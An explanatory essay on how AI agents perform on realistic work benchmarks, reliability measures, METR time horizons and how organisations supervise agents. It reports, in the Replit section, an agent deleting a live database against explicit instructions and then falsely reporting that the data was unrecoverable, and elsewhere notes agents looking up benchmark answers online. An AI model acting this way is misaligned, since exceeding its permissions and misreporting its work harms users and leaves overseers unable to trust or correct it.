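The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

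In October 2025, when models were near parity with humans on GDPval, the best agent produced usable work on only 2.5% of projects in a separate test of freelance work. The difference between doing a task and completing a whole job can't explain all of this gap, because the two tests also cover different kinds of work. Models had much more practice at writing reports than at producing floor plans or animated advertisements. Still, a company that had used "near human parity" to forecast how many freelance projects it could hand over to AI would have been badly wrong.

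That figure is now badly out of date. The table combines the launch result with results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's November comparison, which *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports.

| Date | Model | Acceptable projects | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
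| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the rise by mid-2026 came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This seems fair, since a business would also use the best setup it could find.

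The failures are not always easy to spot. One client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. Anyone who uses an agent with a 41% success rate therefore has to recognise the 59% of jobs it fails, and in a field like architecture this can take almost as much skill as doing the work.

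Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent all of that every time, each acceptable project would have cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

before anyone was paid to check the results. The freelancers' average price was $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate the same budget would come to about $363 per acceptable project. So on these assumptions, agents went from dearer than people to cheaper within a few months, while still failing most of the time.

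In the software tests that Ord analysed, agents' success fell steadily as tasks got longer, but this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. Agents took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as writing down the notes of a piece of music. Managers therefore can't safely choose work for an agent based on how long it would take an employee.

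Even very good freelancers might score below 100% on this test, because it compares their work with that of the person who did the original project. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse, just as maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs. Agents could therefore match human freelancers without scoring 100%.

### Professional exams and everyday errands

*Agents' Last Exam*, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of professions. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, such as financial models and instructions for machining a metal part. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, but the published results cover only the 150 or so that are public. The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of them, and Claude Code running Fable 5 completed 22.0%. (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*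 (2026) reports a best result of 26.2%, from an earlier version of the paper.) These results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, which would probably both do better.

A project counts as complete only if every part of it is correct, but the grader also gives partial scores. The table shows both measures for Codex.

| Difficulty | Completed in full | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 67 tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% |
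| Middle 55 tasks | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest 38 tasks | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Which column is more useful to a buyer depends on whether someone can correct the agent's work before it is used. If an engineer can fix a nearly finished design in ten minutes, the partial score is a better guide to the agent's usefulness. If the factory's machine will cut the metal exactly as instructed, only a complete success counts.

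The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a respected test of working through typed commands. On the Berkeley professional tasks that allow this way of working, it scored 23.3%. The gap again casts doubt on the assumption that a test of one skill measures a broader one. Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of a different agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick program instead of using the software a professional would have used.

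ShellBench, which appeared in November 2026, tests agents on errands rather than professional projects. Koc and colleagues based its 100 tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A task typically comes with nearly 200 files, including outdated notices and records that contradict each other. Tasks are graded with rubrics, and to pass, an agent has to meet every requirement, including safety requirements such as keeping private information out of an email.

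GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, but it ranked first, with 66.4%, when each model ran at its highest effort setting. Newer models have therefore raised the record by about two points at most, depending on the measure.

In one task, the user wants a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it has a private party that evening. Across all models, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, which suggests that they can cope with conflicting records. But only 220 attempts passed, and another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files that settled the choice, which the user had asked for. Someone who has to justify the choice to a friend on a tight budget would want that information,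 but most people would simply book the table.

A more serious omission occurred in a different task, where 646 of 846 plans failed to account for collecting a child from school. Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, about one in nine broke a safety requirement.

The grading has weaknesses too. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded attempts at 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own. People who checked a sample of its verdicts disagreed with 16 of 80 failures and 12 of 198 passes. An attempt fails if it is marked as missing a single requirement, so some good work presumably failed.

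*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result accurately, but its headline may lead readers to underestimate agents rather than overestimate them, as is more common. ShellBench has no human baseline, so a score of 62.5% doesn't show that agents are worse than people. A busy person with 200 untidy files and nine requirements would also fail some of these tasks, perhaps more than four in ten. Still, the score suggests that someone should read an agent's plan before acting on it.

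### Whether agents will pass these tests too

These harder tests are also benchmarks, and recent progress makes it likely that agents will pass them too. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Reading systems passed the harder version of SQuAD in nine months. OSWorld already has a successor, OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. The argument that agents can't do real work because they fail most freelance projects may no longer hold by next year.

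A score of 41.3% can double only once more, so the pace can't continue unchanged. The remaining projects may also be harder than the ones agents have completed. But neither point gives much reason to expect the score to level off far below the human level.

Passing one of these tests would still mean more than passing SQuAD did, because it leaves less for the reader to assume. To conclude from a SQuAD score that a system could do customer service, a reader had to assume that picking phrases out of Wikipedia was a good measure of reading, and that reading was most of the job. If a client would accept an agent's floor plan in place of an architect's, the agent has drawn a usable floor plan. A firm that buys such plans from freelancers would need to assume little more to conclude that the agent could do that work.

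Claims about whole occupations require more than high scores on these tests, because both tests leave out some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks without a checkable answer. They would not accept "design a game with monsters", but would accept rebuilding an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Deciding what a game should be is much of a game designer's job. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that an agent that passes their exam will have demonstrated readiness for sustained work in the profession. Readers drew the same inference from the speech and reading results, though this exam is a much better test.

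Some of the progress on SWE-bench carried over to practical use, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted more changes from newer models. The acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best available when released.

Epoch AI has tried the most direct test, giving agents its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded agents' work on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to colleagues. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities,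 and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, but other employers could copy the method and learn more about how agents would perform in their own workplaces than they could from any public leaderboard.

A practical drawback of realistic tests is that people have to grade them. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It was far too lenient on newer ones, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%, apparently because it couldn't operate the professional software well enough to find the faults. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for choosing between two agents. But a developer that relied on such a judge could announce that its agent matched freelancers long before clients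 would accept the work.

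## AI agents: reliability and supervision

A company that gives an agent similar work every day needs to know whether later results will be as good as the first and how much harm failures will do. A success rate doesn't measure consistency or harm. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may fail on the same 20% every time or on a different 20% each day, and a failure may mean a misnamed file or a deleted one.

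### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, steps and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it keeps working when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer words a request differently.
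- Predictability is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The measure of consistent outcomes is

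consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. Three successes in five score 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of airline request, and both succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same six kinds and always fails on the other four, so its consistency is 1. A manager can give it those six and leave the rest to staff. The second succeeds in three of five attempts at every kind, so its consistency is 0.04, and the manager can't safely give it any of them.

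The measure is less useful for comparing a weak agent with a strong one. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time can't score below 0.64, however erratic it is, because it fails almost everything.

Repeated attempts also produce two very different success rates. If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of succeeding at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

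chance of succeeding every time = pᵏ

If an AI agent succeeds on 60% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. One success is enough for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but an airline needs the agent to succeed every time because each customer gets only one attempt. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), agents that succeed on 60% of single attempts may manage only 25% when they have to succeed repeatedly.

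### Fifteen models, five attempts each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. On τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works on an airline's help desk, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers.

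Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further rounds, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

The researchers publish their scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over both benchmarks, the models' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table uses Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to compare a small early model with a leading recent one.

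| Measure on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 36% | 94% |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was off by 67 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, its owner can estimate how many tasks failed but can't tell which ones. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where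 it is worse in some recent models.

Rule-following and calibration improved a great deal, but consistency improved little. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.83 is roughly what an agent would get if 7 of the 26 airline tasks it attempted gave mixed results, each split four to one. On GAIA, its consistency score was only 0.60. The least accurate model in the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* scored 0.84 for consistency, mostly because it failed consistently.

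The agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to wording. The most reliable agent on GAIA kept 99% of its accuracy when tools failed but only 77% when the researchers reworded the questions, which would reduce its success rate from 68.5% to about 53%. This matters for any service that takes requests from the public, because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

The reliability gains look small partly because many early models already handled failing tools almost perfectly, which left less room for the overall score to rise. Measured by how far models fell short of a perfect score, accuracy and reliability improved at fairly similar rates on τ-bench's airline tasks. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate fell by about three quarters, and the shortfall from perfect reliability fell from 0.30 to 0.11, or by more than 60%. But the shortfall in consistency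 fell by less than a third, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

The researchers tested agents on only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and used one harness for each. They kept 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the others. GPT-4o, an older model that also makes mistakes, judged whether agents had broken rules. Where they could, the researchers turned off the setting that randomly varies a model's output, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Before publishing the final version, they corrected a formula that had given a score of zero to any task with mixed results, and blocked websites where agents had been looking up GAIA's answers.

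The tracker doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are much more capable than the models in the study. One result for a newer model suggests that an upgrade can make an agent less reliable. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, reports in *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same agent tasks, including when it had to succeed repeatedly, though chance could explain some of the differences.

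### How long a task agents can complete

METR's time horizons combine ability and reliability in one figure. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

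success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t where the curve passes through 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth as long. These figures imply a b of about 0.8 and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

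An agent with a 50% average success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once in six attempts on about two thirds of the tasks. With an independent 50% chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks and every time on 2%. So GPT-5 was much more consistent than its average suggests, but retrying helped much less than it would have if the attempts were independent.

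Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still about five and a half times shorter than the 50% horizon, it is now around seven hours.

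The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

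Even an 80% success rate is too low for most unattended work. An agent that handles 50 jobs a day would get about ten wrong, and if it can't flag them, somebody has to check all 50. If five jobs depend on one another, the chance that all five succeed is about a third. In the earlier break-even example, 80% was just enough when failures were cheap, but very expensive failures required 99.5%.

METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human times are for people new to the project, as a freelancer would be. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other work, including operating a computer and driving. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

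METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. To finish a long task, an agent has to get through many steps and recover when one goes wrong, so greater reliability within an attempt raises its success rate. The Princeton study's measure of consistency is whether separate attempts at the same task end the same way, so the two findings do not conflict.

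### Replit's deleted database

In 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build programs by describing what they want, deleted a business's live production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability* adds that the agent then gave a false answer about whether the data could be recovered. Someone who believed a false report that the data was gone might not try to restore it, and could lose it for good.

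A success rate counts this as one failed task, the same as a misspelt heading. Rabanser and colleagues instead calculate

risk = share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity

Each violation is scored 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how harmful it is. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 6%. But the average severity of a violation fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, so GPT-5.5's violations were nearly as harmful, although the 0.6 figure is based on few violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

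Even these weights understate the harm of a disaster, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. A deleted database could cost a business without a backup thousands of times as much as a misfiled document.

### How organisations supervise agents

Many organisations rely on restricted permissions to limit the damage an AI agent can do. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 responses about agents in use or in pilot trials.

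Sixty of these respondents reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five. With only 60 answers, the true share taking at most ten steps could plausibly be from 56% to 79%. The respondents also came largely from events and networks connected to the researchers, so they may not be typical.

Sixteen of the 20 teams set out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares requests to medical insurers first looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but can't change the order. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems and writes a report for engineers, but can't alter the systems. Some teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where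 automatic checks run before any change reaches the real one.

The companies begin with short tasks, few permissions and their own employees as users. These limits resemble a robotaxi's operating domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to drive. Still, among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent.

It is less clear whether the limits will disappear as models improve. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, take them as a sign that agents weren't capable enough to work alone. The researchers, from the data company Surge AI, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks for a simulated shop that sells computer parts. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Pan and colleagues think regular human involvement may last as a deliberate design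 choice.

Repeating the survey would help settle this. Many teams in 2025 used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now far behind the best. If companies using today's models still stop their agents after ten steps, weak models can't be the main reason.

### Why agents may advance faster than cars

The first driverless rides open to the public began in one part of Phoenix, seven years after the Google project leader's 2013 claim about safe driving. AI agents have several advantages that could shorten the gap between claim and deployment.

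Software is much easier to test than self-driving cars. If a task takes an agent ten minutes, a company can run 100 copies at once and finish 3,000 trials in five hours. If none fails, that is good evidence of a failure rate below one in 1,000 on tasks of that kind. A self-driving fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to gather comparable evidence about fatal crashes.

Owners can also discard an agent's bad work and have it try again, as long as the agent works on a copy. And a supervised agent can save enough labour to pay for itself while it still makes many mistakes. A reviewer might need only half an hour to check work that would have taken a person a day. A supervised robotaxi, by contrast, needs as many people as an ordinary taxi, because a safety driver has to sit in the car for the whole journey.

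An improvement in one model can also help many kinds of work at once. If a new model is better at detecting its own errors, programmers, accountants and travel agents can all benefit within weeks, though each still has to test it on their own work. Costs are falling quickly too. By the earlier estimate, the cost of an acceptable freelance project fell from about $950 to $363 within months.

The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust illustrates several of these advantages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully, so the work had to depend heavily on automatic checks. Such checks suit a port well because the old program already produces the right answers.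 Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs, compare the results, and keep using the old one until they trust the new one.

Time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly agents could become reliable. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and GPT-5's curve is typical, agents will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after they reach 50%, and 99% about two and a half years after they reach 50%. The 99% estimate is a long extrapolation and applies only to software tasks like METR's, but it is still much shorter than seven years.

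### Work that is hard to check or undo

Most work has no older program that already gives the right answers. Pan and colleagues found that coding was unusual in having fast automatic checks. The insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Even in coding, maintainers rejected about half or more of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

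METR's November update found a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Without a quick way to recognise good work, somebody who runs an agent 100 times has to read all 100 results.

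Some actions can't be undone because they affect people outside the company. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to fly to a funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The airline could correct the chatbot afterwards, but the customer had already relied on its answer. A leaked medical record is worse because compensation can't make it private again.

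A company can require human approval before such actions, but approval catches errors only if the reviewer pays attention. Reviewers, like safety drivers, may become less attentive as the system improves. An employee who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row may barely read the next one.

Copies of one model also share its faults. A clerk who misreads a refund policy affects only her own customers, but if a widely used model misreads that kind of policy, every company that uses it for refunds may make the same mistake on the same day. Using a second company's model as a checker may help less than it seems. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that models from rival laboratories fail the same tasks in the same way. A checker that fails in the same way as the agent will miss most of the agent's mistakes.

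A developer can correct a fault in an AI agent for all its customers at once, which no employer can do with its clerks. But the update that corrects the fault may also change behaviour that customers depend on. Pan and colleagues found that new models could break agents that worked well with the old ones, so some teams kept the old models running alongside the new.
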